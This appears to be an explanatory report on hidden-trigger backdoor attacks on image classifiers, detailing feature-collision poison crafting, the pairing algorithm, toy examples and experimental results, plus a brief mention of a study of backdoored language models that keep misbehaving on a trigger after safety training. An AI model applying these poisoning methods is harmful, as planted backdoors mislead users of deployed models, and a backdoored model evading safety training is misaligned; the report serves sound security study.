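# Hidden-trigger backdoor attacks: poisoned images that never show the trigger

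## Backdoors, correct labels and features

In a hidden-trigger backdoor attack, the attacker slightly alters a small share of the images used to train an image classifier. The trained model still classifies ordinary images correctly, but it misclassifies images of one class when the attacker pastes a chosen pattern, the trigger, on them. The altered training images look normal, have correct labels and do not contain the trigger, which the attacker first uses against the trained model. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash, 2020), which first circulated in 2019, introduced the method.

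The hidden-trigger attack is a form of data poisoning, so it works through the training data. Like other backdoor (or trojan) attacks, it leaves the model behaving normally until the trigger appears. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) dates the first work on backdoors in deep neural networks to 2017.

### From pixels to features to a class

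A neural network receives an image as a grid of pixel values, usually whole numbers from 0 to 255 for each of three colours, and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds constants and applies a simple non-linear function. In the convolutional networks common in image work, early layers respond to edges and patches of colour, and later layers combine these into more complex shapes. An image's features are the numbers that an inner layer computes from it. AlexNet, the network used in most of Saha and colleagues' experiments, computes 4,096 features for each photograph just before its last layer. The last layer turns these features into a score for each class, and the model outputs the class with the highest score.

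The last layer receives only an image's features, not its pixels, so the model gives nearly the same answer to two images with nearly the same features, however different they look to a person. Classifiers rely on this in normal use, because two photographs of the same breed of dog share few pixel values. But a computer search over tiny pixel changes can also find a picture that still looks like a dog and has features close to those of something else.

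Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the model's answers are from the labels. From-scratch training starts with random weights and changes all of them, which takes a lot of data and computation. Many users therefore download a network that someone else has trained on a large image collection and fine-tune it on a smaller set of their own. In frozen-feature fine-tuning, a common variant, the user retrains only the last layer or layers and uses the rest unchanged as a feature extractor.

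An attacker can compute the features of any image in advance if the victim starts from a public network and freezes it, because the attacker can download the same network. When the victim trains from scratch, the final features do not exist until training ends, and the altered images help to shape them.

### BadNets: a patch and a false label

The standard backdoor method comes from Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*. The attacker picks a source class, whose images the model should get wrong, and a target class, which the model should name instead. The attacker then pastes a small patch on some source images. Saha and colleagues write the pasting as

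s̃ = s ⊙ (1 − m) + p ⊙ m

where s is the source image, p the patch, and m a mask that equals 1 where the patch goes and 0 everywhere else; ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. The result, s̃, is a patched source image. The attacker labels it with the target class and adds it to the training data. Clean source images with correct labels are in the data too, so the patch is what separates the two groups, and the model learns to treat it as evidence for the target class.

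Gu and colleagues tried this on a set of 8,612 images of American traffic signs. Their triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note. The backdoored models classified 90% to 94% of stop signs with a trigger as speed-limit signs. Their average accuracy on clean images was between 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for a model without a backdoor, so a user who tested them on clean images would have had little reason to suspect a backdoor. When the researchers put a yellow Post-it on a real stop sign near their office, the model classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. They also found groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that became active only when the trigger was in the picture, which shows that the networks had learned the trigger as a feature.

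Someone inspecting the training data could notice the attack, because stop signs are plainly mislabelled as speed limits and the same sticker appears in many images.

Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, measured how easily an inspector could find the false labels. They hid 100 BadNets-style poisons among 50,000 training images, trained a simple classifier on 1,024 images known to be clean, and used it to rank the whole training set by how badly each label fitted its image. An inspector who checked the 300 worst matches would find about 20 of the poisons. Even a few obviously mislabelled images with the same mark in the corner are enough to expose both the attack and its trigger.

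### Degrees of concealment

An attacker can start by avoiding false labels. Current papers such as *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) call an attack dirty-label if the attacker changes the labels and clean-label if the true ones stay. The simplest clean-label version of BadNets pastes the patch on images of the target class and leaves their labels alone. Turner and colleagues found that this hardly works. Even at a poisoning rate of 25%, the attack succeeded more than half the time for only one class. If the target class is birds, for example, a model can recognise the images by the bird, so it tends to learn little from the patch. Turner and colleagues therefore made the bird harder to recognise before pasting the patch, using small distortions that a person would overlook. This made the model rely more on the patch. The poisoned images have correct labels but still show the trigger.

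Other attacks make the trigger faint or disguise it. Turner and colleagues tried adding or subtracting as little as 16 from the pixel values under the pattern, instead of painting it in solid black and white, and then used the full-strength pattern at test time. *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization* (2019) describes how to write a short text into the lowest-order bits of the pixels. Guo and colleagues also list triggers that slightly warp the whole image or add what looks like a reflection in a window pane. They report 96.6% success for a lowest-bit trigger in 4% of the training images, and close to 100% for warping, though both of those attacks still use false labels. More recently, *IU* (2026) gives each target class its own trigger, which stays imperceptible even in enlarged pictures. But a faint trigger involves a compromise. In the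 steganographic attack, a longer text was easier for the network to pick up but less well hidden from people.

Even a faint trigger is still in the training data, where a suitable tool might find it. Hidden-trigger attacks in the strict sense, the subject here, leave the trigger out of the training data. The attacker makes each poison by slightly changing an ordinary photograph of the target class, called the base image. The poison still looks like its class, so its label is correct. Saha and colleagues choose the changes so that the poison's features come close to those of a patched source image, a technique known as feature collision. *Sleeper Agent*, a later paper by Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021), uses gradient matching, which means choosing the changes so that training on the poisons moves the model's weights in the direction the attacker wants.

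Most general definitions of a backdoor do not allow for poisoned images that never show the trigger. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, describes the attacker adding a backdoor pattern to both the poisoned samples and the test samples, and Guo and colleagues assume the same in their formal account. A hidden-trigger attack fits only the test-time half of these definitions, so a defence that looks for a repeated pattern in the training images will not find one. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, a survey by Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), puts "clean-label / feature-collision" in a single category, although a clean-label poison may have a visible trigger patch in its corner.

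### What the attacker can do and know

In *BadNets*, the attacker trains the model. The user either outsources all of the training or downloads a finished model, so the attacker can change the data, labels, training settings or weights. A hidden-trigger attacker can only supply some of the training data.

In one class pair that Saha and colleagues tested, warplanes are the source class and French bulldogs are the target class. The attacker chooses a patch and keeps it secret, slightly alters photographs of French bulldogs, and puts them online. The victim collects these photographs, labels them "French bulldog" because that is what they show, and uses them to train the victim model. If the model does well on clean test images, the victim deploys it. The attacker waits until then to paste the patch on a picture of a warplane, which the model should now classify as a French bulldog.

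So the attacker acts before training and after deployment, but takes no part in the labelling or training in between. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) point out in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* that outsiders can place corrupted data on the web and wait for scrapers to collect it, and that some datasets are too large to check by hand. The need for access after deployment is harder to meet. NIST notes that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control over both training data and test data. An attacker who can publish images but cannot show the patch to the deployed model gains nothing from a hidden trigger.

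Results depend heavily on how much the attacker knows about the victim model, which varies between experiments. In a white-box test, the attacker has the victim's weights, or at least those of the frozen feature extractor. In a grey-box test, the attacker knows the architecture (the arrangement of layers) but not the weights. In a black-box test, the attacker knows neither. NIST defines these categories slightly differently and also counts knowledge of the training data. An attacker without the victim's network must make the poisons on a substitute, called a surrogate model, and hope that they also work on the victim model.

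### Three measures, with an example

The perturbation bound ε is the most that any pixel value in a poison z may differ from the same value in its base image b, so ‖z − b‖∞ ≤ ε. The poison budget is the number or share of training images that the attacker may change. The attack success rate is the share of patched source images that the victim model assigns to the target class.

One experiment by Souri and colleagues shows all three together. They used CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training pictures in ten equal classes, and set ε at 16 on the scale of 0 to 255. A pixel value of 120 in a base image could therefore end up between 104 and 136. The budget was 500 poisons, or 1% of the training set. All of them came from the target class, so the attacker changed one in ten of that class's 5,000 images. The average success rate was 85.27%, so the victim model would put about 853 of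 1,000 patched source images in the target class. Accuracy on clean images fell only slightly, from 92.31% to 92.16%.

These figures are hard to compare across papers. Saha and colleagues added 100 poisons to 800 clean target images and trained the model to tell these from 800 source images. They report this as poisoning 12.5% of the target data, but the poisons made up about 6% of all the training data. Percentages can mislead even when papers calculate them the same way. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) kept the poisoned share at 1% while varying the size of the dataset, and the success of the attacks they tested changed with no consistent trend. A poisoning budget should therefore include the number of poisons as well as the percentage.

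Papers also measure attack success differently. Turner and colleagues count triggered images from every class except the target class, whereas hidden-trigger papers mostly count triggered images from a single source class, which is an easier task for the attacker. In their two-class tests, Saha and colleagues report the model's accuracy on patched source images, so 40% accuracy means the attack succeeded on 60% of them.

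### Names that mislead

Some authors use "hidden trigger" for a trigger that is in the training data but hard to notice. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attack on NLP Models via Linguistic Style Manipulation* (2022), the trigger is a writing style into which the attacker paraphrases sentences. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) also refers to a hidden trigger in the training corpus. *Everyone's a little bit racist* (2026) uses the term in the strict sense, for a trigger that is absent from the poisons and appears only when the model is in use. Souri and colleagues distinguish the two by calling the hard-to-see kind "invisible".

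*Sleeper Agent*, the 2021 image attack, is unrelated to "Sleeper Agents", a 2024 paper from the AI company Anthropic. In the 2021 work, Souri and colleagues studied how an outsider could plant a backdoor without showing the trigger. In the Anthropic work, Hubinger and colleagues studied whether a developer could remove an existing backdoor. They trained language models to misbehave when a trigger appeared and found that the behaviour could survive standard safety training, according to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025).

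The word "target" is also ambiguous. Schwarzschild and colleagues use it for the image that the attacker wants misclassified, which belongs to what this report calls the source class. In this report, the target class is always the wrong class that the attacker wants the model to predict. In the main attacks, the poisons also come from this class.

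## The original attack: poisons that imitate patched images in feature space

The hidden-trigger attack builds on an earlier method that uses no trigger. In *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) showed that an attacker can make a model misclassify one particular photograph by adding a single correctly labelled image to its training data. Saha and colleagues kept the core of this method, feature collision, and adapted it to work on any photograph of the source class with the trigger on it.

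### Poison Frogs: one photograph, one poison

The attacker chooses a source image s, for example a certain photograph of a fish, which the model should take for a dog. The photograph itself stays as it is. The attacker takes a picture of a dog as the base image b and computes a poison z from it:

z = argminₓ ‖f(x) − f(s)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

Here f(x) stands for the features of a picture x in the second-to-last layer, and "argmin" means the picture that makes the sum smallest. The first term measures how far the picture's features are from the fish's, the second measures how far its pixels are from the dog's, and β sets the balance between the two terms.

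The search starts from the dog photograph and alternates between two steps. The attacker first calculates how each pixel affects the feature distance and shifts all the pixels slightly in the direction that reduces it. This is gradient descent, the usual way to train a network, but applied to the pixels while the weights stay fixed. The attacker then moves the picture part of the way back towards the original dog photograph. After up to 1,000 rounds, the picture still looks like the dog but has nearly the same features as the fish.

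The victim labels the poison "dog" because it shows a dog. A last layer trained only on clean images would classify it as a fish, so training it to match the label moves the decision boundary, the surface in feature space where the two classes have equal scores. If only the last layer changes, this boundary is flat, and it turns until the poison is on the dog side. The fish photograph has almost the same features as the poison, so it tends to end up on the dog side too.

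Shafahi and colleagues tested this on InceptionV3, a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They retrained its last layer on 900 dog images and 900 fish images. They repeated the experiment for 1,099 test photographs, using one poison for each, and the attack always succeeded. The network's median confidence in the wrong answer was 99.6%, and average accuracy on the test set fell by 0.2% from 99.5%. The boundary turned by 23 degrees on average. The attack also succeeded every time when they replaced the β term with a fixed limit of 2 on the change to any pixel value.

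They do not expect such perfect results in general, because the last layer had more adjustable weights (2,048) than training images (1,801) and so could fit any set of labels, including the poison's. When they retrained all the layers of a small AlexNet, a single poison failed. The decision boundary hardly moved. Instead, the earlier layers changed, and the poison's features moved back among those of its own class. They then used 50 poisons made from different base images and blended a faint copy of the source image, at up to 30% opacity, into each. This got a bird classified as a dog in about 60% of attempts.

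### From one photograph to any patched photograph

Poison Frogs requires the attacker to know in advance exactly which photograph the model will classify, but a backdoor does not. In the warplane example, the attacker wants the model to label any patched photograph of a warplane as a French bulldog, wherever the patch is, including photographs that have not been taken yet.

Saha and colleagues therefore replaced the source image s in the formula with a patched source image s̃. The attacker makes it as in BadNets and can move the patch by changing the mask m. The poison is then the picture z that solves

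minimise ‖f(z) − f(s̃)‖² subject to ‖z − b‖∞ < ε

This is nearly the same as the version of Poison Frogs with a fixed pixel limit. Saha and colleagues set the limit at 16 in most experiments, eight times the limit Shafahi and colleagues used.

Used alone, the formula produces a poison that matches the features of one whole picture, including the particular warplane, its background and the position of the patch. Saha and colleagues warn that a model trained on this poison may be fooled only by the same photograph with the patch in the same place. For a usable backdoor, the attacker needs poisons that match the features patched warplanes have in common.

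Two changes achieve this. The attacker draws new source photographs and new patch positions in every round of the search, so no poison can become fitted to the details of one picture. Saha and colleagues took this idea from work on universal adversarial perturbations, which are single patterns of pixel changes that fool a network on many images. The attacker also makes many poisons together, because the features of patched warplanes vary too much for one poison to represent them.

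With many poisons, the attacker has to decide which poison should approach which patched image. If each poison moved towards the nearest one, many of them could crowd around a few patched images that happen to be close to the target class. Saha and colleagues avoid this by pairing each poison with a different patched image. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Draw K base images from the target class and start each poison as a copy of one of them.
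2. Draw K images from the source class and paste the trigger on each at a random position.
3. Compute the features of all the poisons and patched images. Go through the poisons one by one, pair each with the nearest patched image that is still free, and remove the pair from the list.
4. Shift the pixels of every poison by one gradient step that reduces the sum of the squared feature distances within the pairs. If a pixel value now differs from the base image by more than ε, set it back to the limit.
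5. Return to step 2 with new patched images, and stop when the distances are small.

The fourth step is called projected gradient descent because it moves the picture and then projects it back into the permitted range. The pairing in the third step is greedy, taking the best available match each time. The Hungarian algorithm would find the pairing with the smallest total distance, but it is slower. With K set to 100 and 5,000 rounds, Saha and colleagues needed about five minutes on one graphics card to make 100 poisons.

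### A toy example with three poisons

Suppose a frozen network computes only two features. For clean photographs of warplanes, the source class, the first feature is between 1 and 4 and the second is between 0 and 1. For clean photographs of French bulldogs, the target class, the first is between 8 and 10 and the second is between 0 and 3. A last layer trained on clean data separates the classes with a vertical line where the first feature equals 6. Adding a patch to a warplane raises the second feature to between 5 and 7 but leaves the first low, so the clean model still classifies patched warplanes correctly.

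The attacker starts three poisons from photographs of bulldogs with the features (8, 1), (9, 3) and (10, 0), and draws three patched warplanes, A, B and C. The squared distances between them are:

| Poison | A (3, 5) | B (2, 7) | C (1, 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (8, 1) | 41 | 72 | 74 |
| 2 (9, 3) | 40 | 65 | 73 |
| 3 (10, 0) | 74 | 113 | 117 |

All three poisons are closest to A. The greedy method starts with poison 1 and pairs it with A. Poison 2 then gets B, the nearer of the two that remain, and poison 3 gets C, for a total distance of 223. The best pairing (1 with C, 2 with B and 3 with A) would give 213, but the difference matters little because the attacker draws new patched warplanes in the next round.

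If the gradient step moves each poison a quarter of the way to its partner, the poisons reach (6.75, 2), (7.25, 4) and (7.75, 1.5). They still look like bulldogs. Suppose that after many rounds with different warplanes, they end up at (4, 5), (3, 6) and (3, 5), close to where patched warplanes usually lie.

The victim now trains the last layer on the clean photographs and the three poisons, all with correct labels. The old boundary would put the poisons on the warplane side, so training has to move the boundary. The line where the two features add up to 6 would work. The sum is at most 5 for clean warplanes, at least 8 for clean bulldogs, and 9, 9 and 8 for the poisons, so every training image is on the correct side.

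A new patched warplane at (2, 6) has a sum of 8, and the model classifies it as a bulldog. Another at (0, 5) has a sum of 5, so the model still classifies it as a warplane and the attack fails. No vertical line could have separated the training images, because some clean warplanes have a first feature of 4, higher than that of two of the poisons. The last layer therefore has to use the second feature, which the patch raises, so the model learns to respond to the patch without training on any picture that contains it.

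Goldblum and colleagues similarly describe feature collision as filling a region of feature space with examples of one class in the hope that the model will assign the whole region to that class. Saha and colleagues found the same pattern when they plotted the real features of one pair of ImageNet classes in two dimensions. Before the attack, most patched source images were on the correct side of the boundary. Afterwards, the boundary had shifted, putting some of them on the target side.

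### How Saha and colleagues tested the attack

Most of the tests used photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. For each class in a pair, Saha and colleagues set aside 200 images for making poisons, 800 for training and 100 for testing. The attacker therefore never used the test photographs or the victim's clean training images.

The victim model was an AlexNet pretrained on ImageNet. Saha and colleagues froze every layer except the last, which they trained from random initialization to tell the two classes apart. The tests were white-box, because they made the poisons using features from the same network, taken from the second-to-last layer (fc7). The attack weakened when they let the victim retrain more layers. Schwarzschild and colleagues also point out that the fine-tuning data overlapped with the pretraining data, whereas someone who downloads a pretrained network usually wants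 to use it on new data.

Saha and colleagues made ten triggers by generating random 4 by 4 colour grids and enlarging them to 30 by 30 pixel patches with smooth transitions. Each patch covers less than 2% of a 224 by 224 pixel image. They picked one trigger at random for each pair of classes. With ε at 16, they made 400 poisons, kept the 100 closest to patched images in feature space, and added these to the 800 clean target images. The 400 poisons came from 200 base photographs, so the team must have used some photographs more than once. To test the model, they pasted the trigger at ten random positions on each of the 100 source test images, which gave 1,000 patched images per pair.

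The original experiments used ten randomly chosen class pairs, such as unicycle and partridge or coffeepot and Scottish deerhound. They also used ten pairs picked by hand to control how different the classes were, and ten pairs of dog breeds to test whether the attack worked on classes that look alike.

Ten more pairs came from CIFAR-10, whose images are only 32 by 32 pixels. For these, Saha and colleagues used a smaller version of AlexNet and 1,500 clean training images per class. They added 800 poisons and kept an 8 by 8 patch in one corner, because a patch at a random position could have covered the whole object.

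### Results on pairs of classes

The table gives the average accuracy over ten pairs in each group. The last two columns cover only source images with the trigger on them.

| Class pairs | Clean images, clean model | Clean images, poisoned model | Patched images, clean model | Patched images, poisoned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, random | 99.3% | 98.2% | 98.7% | 43.7% |
| ImageNet, hand-picked | 98.0% | 99.6% | 99.7% | 42.8% |
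| ImageNet, dog breeds | 96.2% | 94.4% | 94.7% | 41.9% |
| CIFAR-10, random | 100.0% | 97.1% | 99.3% | 18.2% |

On the random ImageNet pairs, the poisons reduced accuracy on patched images from 98.7% to 43.7%, while accuracy on clean images fell by about one percentage point. The patch had almost no effect on a clean model, so the poisons caused nearly all of the drop on patched images. Dog breeds were about as easy to attack as unrelated classes.

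These were two-class tests, so random guessing would get 50% of the patched images right. An accuracy of 43.7% suggests that the new boundary usually runs through the middle of the patched images, leaving many on the correct side. The results varied widely between pairs, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points.

The attack was much stronger on CIFAR-10, where accuracy on patched images fell from 99.3% to 18.2%, but the conditions favoured the attacker. The 800 poisons made up about 35% of the target-class training images, compared with 11% in the main ImageNet test. The patch covered about 6% of the image and was always in the same position.

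Schwarzschild and colleagues also object that ten trials are too few for a reliable estimate. They rebuilt the CIFAR-10 experiment with an adapted AlexNet and ran it 100 times with different class pairs and pretrained models, training the last layer on all ten classes. The attack succeeded in 69% of the trials, with a standard error of under 5 percentage points. The original figures implied 82%, but the victim model in that experiment had only two classes to distinguish.

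The ImageNet tests, like the dog and fish experiment in *Poison Frogs*, also used a last layer with more features than training images. With 4,096 features and only 1,700 images, that layer could probably fit every poison perfectly. The attack doesn't need this advantage, because it also worked on the CIFAR-10 model, which had 512 features and 3,800 training images.

### The pixel limit and the size of the patch

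Saha and colleagues then varied one setting at a time on the random ImageNet pairs. The pixel limit, ε, made little difference. Accuracy on patched images was 46.0% with ε at 8, 43.7% at 16 and 42.2% at 32, and these gaps are much smaller than the variation between class pairs. An attacker can therefore halve the limit and make the changes less visible with little loss of effectiveness. Reducing ε from 16 to 8 mattered somewhat more on CIFAR-10, where Schwarzschild and colleagues found that success fell from 69% to 59%.

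The size of the patch mattered far more:

| Patch size | Share of the picture | Accuracy on patched images |
|---|---|---|
| 15 × 15 | 0.4% | 63.0% |
| 30 × 30 | 1.8% | 43.7% |
| 60 × 60 | 7.2% | 11.8% |

A large patch may strengthen the backdoor, but it can also hide the object, as Saha and colleagues note. Separating the two effects would require testing a clean model on the same photographs with patches of each size. The paper reports this control only for the 30 by 30 patch, where a clean model classified the patched photographs with 98.7% accuracy.

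The reported results don't separate the errors caused by the backdoor from those caused by the largest patch hiding the object. The backdoor probably caused most of them, because a patch that covers 7% of a picture will rarely hide a whole warplane. The CIFAR-10 patch covered a similar share and hardly affected clean models, but it was in a corner, where it would seldom have covered the object.

Schwarzschild and colleagues also found that the attack worked less often with smaller patches, which are harder to notice. In their version of the CIFAR-10 experiment, it succeeded 20% of the time with a 3 by 3 patch, 33% with a 5 by 5 patch and 69% with the original 8 by 8 patch.

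### The number of poisons, and a near-tie with BadNets

More poisons also made the attack stronger. Saha and colleagues compared their poisons with the same number of falsely labelled BadNets poisons. The shares in the table are calculated from a total that includes the poisons.

| Poisons | Share of target-class training images | Accuracy on clean images, hidden trigger | Accuracy on patched images, hidden trigger | Accuracy on patched images, BadNets |
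|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 98.8% | 60.5% | 55.5% |
| 100 | 11% | 98.2% | 43.7% | 42.4% |
| 200 | 20% | 97.6% | 30.0% | 27.0% |
| 400 | 33% | 96.1% | 21.4% | 22.3% |

The hidden-trigger attack and BadNets were almost equally effective, although BadNets poisons are far easier to spot. An automatic detection method that Saha and colleagues tried missed all of the hidden-trigger poisons in most class pairs.

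The near-tie is understandable because the last layer of a frozen network receives only features. A poison with exactly the same features as a patched warplane would affect that layer's training just as the patched warplane would if it were labeled "French bulldog". The comparison was also closely matched, since the BadNets poisons were the patched images saved while making the hidden-trigger poisons, according to the instructions that Saha and colleagues published with their code. The BadNets results are therefore a rough estimate of the best that feature collision can achieve against a frozen network, and the small gaps between the two attacks suggest that the poisons' features were close to those of the patched images.

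The stronger results require the attacker to supply a large part of one class. To check how realistic this is, Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for the name of each CIFAR-10 class and recorded where the first 100 pictures came from. The most common source supplied between 5 and 14 of them, depending on the class. By that measure, an attacker who controls one popular website might be able to supply the 11% used in the main experiment. To reach 33%, the attacker would need several websites or a victim who collects data from fewer sources.

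### Classifiers with more classes

A test with more than two classes shows whether the trigger makes the model predict the target class specifically or just causes errors. Saha and colleagues combined their ten random ImageNet pairs into one 20-class task with about 1,100 clean training images per class. They added 400 poisons to the target class and still trained only the last layer.

When the attack used a single source class, the model assigned 69.3% of that class's patched images to the target class. Random guessing would put 5% of them there, so confusion cannot explain the result. The rate was close to the 78.6% that the attack achieved with 400 poisons in the two-class test. The success rate again depended on the classes, with a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points.

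The attack was much weaker when the attacker wanted the trigger to work on every other class, with the model assigning 30.7% of patched images to the target class. Saha and colleagues explain that patched images from 19 classes are spread widely across feature space, so a small set of poisons cannot represent them all. The attack works best when the attacker knows in advance what kind of object will carry the patch.

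They also trained the last layer on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, again with a single source class. The success rate was 36.0% with 400 poisons, 49.2% with 600, 59.2% with 800 and 63.4% with 1,000. Even 1,000 poisons are less than 0.1% of a training set of more than a million images. But if the target class again had about 1,100 clean images, the poisons would make up almost half of that class.

### Later tests on other networks

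Members of the same group later repeated the 1,000-class experiment on newer networks. Subramanya, Koohpayegani and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Robustness of Vision Transformers to Backdoor Attacks*, used the same ten class pairs and 600 poisons, and trained only the last layer. They describe 600 poisons as 0.05% of the dataset, although this is about a third of the target class. Their average success rates were:

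| Network | BadNets | Hidden trigger |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 63.0% | 55.0% |
| ResNet18 | 56.2% | 41.8% |
| ResNet50 | 52.4% | 34.8% |
| ViT-Base | 69.6% | 61.4% |
| CaiT | 68.7% | 81.6% |
| PatchConv | 46.2% | 38.4% |
| ResMLP | 27.0% | 23.2% |

The near-tie with BadNets did not hold here. On ResNet50, a convolutional network, the hidden-trigger attack was almost 18 percentage points weaker than BadNets. One possible reason is that the search could not bring the poisons' features as close to those of patched images as it had in AlexNet. This does not explain the exception, CaiT, where the hidden-trigger attack did better than BadNets.

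ViT-Base and CaiT are vision transformers, which divide a picture into small squares and use attention to set how much each square influences the others. Subramanya and colleagues suspected that attention lets a few squares containing the trigger dominate the result. To test this, they trained two versions of a smaller transformer, one with attention and one that combined the squares using simpler layers with fixed weights. The hidden-trigger attack succeeded 56.2% of the time with attention and 37.4% without it, though the version without attention was also less accurate on clean images (72.7% compared with 78.2%).

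*Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers* (Subramanya, Saha and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of this work, reports that none of the clean models tested as a control assigned any patched source image to the target class. The poisons therefore account for the attack's success with 30-by-30-pixel patches in the 1,000-class setting.

Success rates also differed greatly between pairs of classes. On ViT-Base, they ranged from 32% for can openers classified as cockatoos to 84% for electric locomotives classified as tiger beetles. On ResNet50, they ranged from 6% to 60%. Subramanya and colleagues attribute such differences to how similar the two classes are, but the network must matter too, because the success rate for slot machines classified as Australian terriers was 6% on ResNet50 and 56% on ViT-Base. An attacker who does not know which network the victim will use therefore cannot tell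 from the classes alone whether the backdoor is likely to work.

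## Why the original attack is confined to fine-tuning

In nearly all the successful tests so far, the victim froze the layers that compute the features, and the attacker had a copy of those layers. The hidden-trigger attack needs both conditions because a poison is made to resemble a patched source image in the features computed by one set of weights, and other weights may not preserve the resemblance.

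### Two pictures that match under one network only

As an example, two tiny networks each compute two features from two-by-two-pixel grey pictures. Network A subtracts the right pixel from the left in each row, and network B subtracts the bottom pixel from the top in each column.

The attacker has network A, and ε is 16. To make the poison, the attacker takes a plain grey base image, brightens its left column by 16 and darkens its right column by 16.

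| Picture | Top row | Bottom row | Features under A | Features under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base image | 120, 120 | 120, 120 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Poison | 136, 104 | 136, 104 | (32, 32) | (0, 0) |
| Patched source image | 200, 168 | 60, 28 | (32, 32) | (140, 140) |

Under network A, the poison and the patched source image have the same features, so any last layer must put them in the same class. Under network B, the poison has the same features as its base image, and these are far from those of the patched source image. A victim who uses network B has added one more ordinary, correctly labeled picture of the target class, and the model learns nothing about the trigger from it.

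Real networks differ less than A and B do, because networks trained on similar photographs tend to learn some similar features. A collision made on one network can therefore partly hold on another.

Fine-tuning all the layers is an intermediate case, because the weights start at the values the attacker expects and then change. Suppose training moves the weights a tenth of the way from A to B. The poison's features are then (28.8, 28.8) and the patched source image's are (42.8, 42.8), so the poison is still closer to the patched image than to its base. Halfway to B, the poison's features are (16, 16) and the patched image's are (86, 86), so the poison is much closer to its base.

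Training can also break the collision, as it did when Shafahi and colleagues retrained every layer of an AlexNet. The network can reduce its loss on a poison by moving the decision boundary, which is what the attacker wants, or by changing the earlier layers so that the poison's features return to the target class. Freezing those layers prevents the second change.

From-scratch training is harder still for the attacker. The victim's final weights depend on their random starting values and the order of the training images. The attacker can train a surrogate model and craft poisons whose features match those of triggered images in that model, but nothing makes the victim's weights match the surrogate's. Throughout training, the victim model is also trained on each poison with its correct label, alongside many clean images of the same kind of object.

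### The first sign, in the 2019 paper

Saha and colleagues expected the attack to weaken if the victim retrained more of the network, because their usual poisons matched fc7 features, which would then change. To test this, they made new poisons that matched features from conv5, the last convolutional layer, which comes before the three fully connected layers fc6, fc7 and fc8. They then trained either fc8 alone or all three fully connected layers from random weights, on the ten random pairs of ImageNet classes.

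| Layers trained | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy on patched images |
|---|---|---|
| fc8 | 98.4% | 50.4% |
| fc6, fc7 and fc8 | 98.3% | 64.6% |

The attack succeeded on about half of the patched images when the victim trained one layer and on about 35% when the victim trained three. The standard deviations across class pairs were 16 and 18 percentage points, larger than the gap between the two results, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

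This experiment favored the attacker because conv5 stayed frozen in both runs, so the features that the poisons imitated never changed. The drop probably occurred because the match was close but imperfect. Two images with nearly the same conv5 features will usually have nearly the same fc7 features if the layers in between are frozen. If the victim trains those layers from scratch, their more than 50 million weights can learn to pick up the remaining differences. Saha and colleagues did not report a test in which the victim retrained the matched layer.

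### One change at a time

Schwarzschild and colleagues tested the attack much more widely in a benchmark that first circulated in 2020 and appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2021. They changed the conditions of their reconstructed CIFAR-10 experiment, again running 100 trials for each result. In every row below, the victim trained only the last layer.

| Change to the reconstructed experiment | Success rate |
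|---|---|
| None (AlexNet, 800 poisons, ε of 16, 8 × 8 patch) | 69% |
| ε of 8 | 59% |
| A different 8 × 8 pattern | 51% |
| 25 poisons in a training set of 2,500 | 43% |
| 5 × 5 patch | 33% |
| ResNet-18 pretrained on separate data | 25% |
| 3 × 3 patch | 20% |
| ResNet-18 instead of AlexNet | 18% |
| Data augmentation during pretraining | 11% |
| Poisons made on AlexNet, victim uses ResNet-18 | 2% |

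The standard errors are at most 5 percentage points, so most of these drops are far too large to be chance.

Data augmentation, which means training on randomly cropped and mirrored copies of the images, is routine because it improves accuracy. It raised AlexNet's accuracy on clean test images from 77.35% to 84.30% and reduced the attack's success rate by 58 percentage points. Replacing AlexNet with ResNet-18, a more modern convolutional network with 18 layers, reduced the success rate by 51 points. The original attack therefore worked best on AlexNet trained without augmentation, and few people would choose either that network or that training method.

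Schwarzschild and colleagues don't explain why these two changes matter so much. The better networks may respond less to a small patch. The attack relies on the patch moving an image's features away from those of clean source images. If a network gives a patched warplane almost the same features as a clean one, poisons that imitate patched warplanes will also have features close to those of hundreds of clean, correctly labeled warplanes, which outweigh the poisons. This would also explain why small patches work badly, but it remains a guess until someone measures how far the patch moves the features in each network.

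The last row of the table is the closest real counterpart to networks A and B. The victim's features were frozen, but the attacker had made the poisons on a different network. This mismatch reduced success against ResNet-18 from 18% to 2%. In the 18% test, the attacker evidently had the ResNet-18 too, because the benchmark treats an unfamiliar architecture as a separate case.

### Does separate pretraining data protect the victim?

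Schwarzschild and colleagues removed the overlap between pretraining and fine-tuning data by pretraining networks on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 different classes, and fine-tuning them on CIFAR-10. The attack succeeded 25% of the time, and they conclude that proper transfer learning may be less vulnerable.

For the hidden-trigger attack, this conclusion doesn't follow. The test also replaced AlexNet with ResNet-18, and that change alone had lowered the attack's success rate to 18%. The test's 25% is higher than that, so it is not evidence that separate data helped the victim. The CIFAR-100 networks had also been trained with augmentation, which makes the comparison even harder to interpret.

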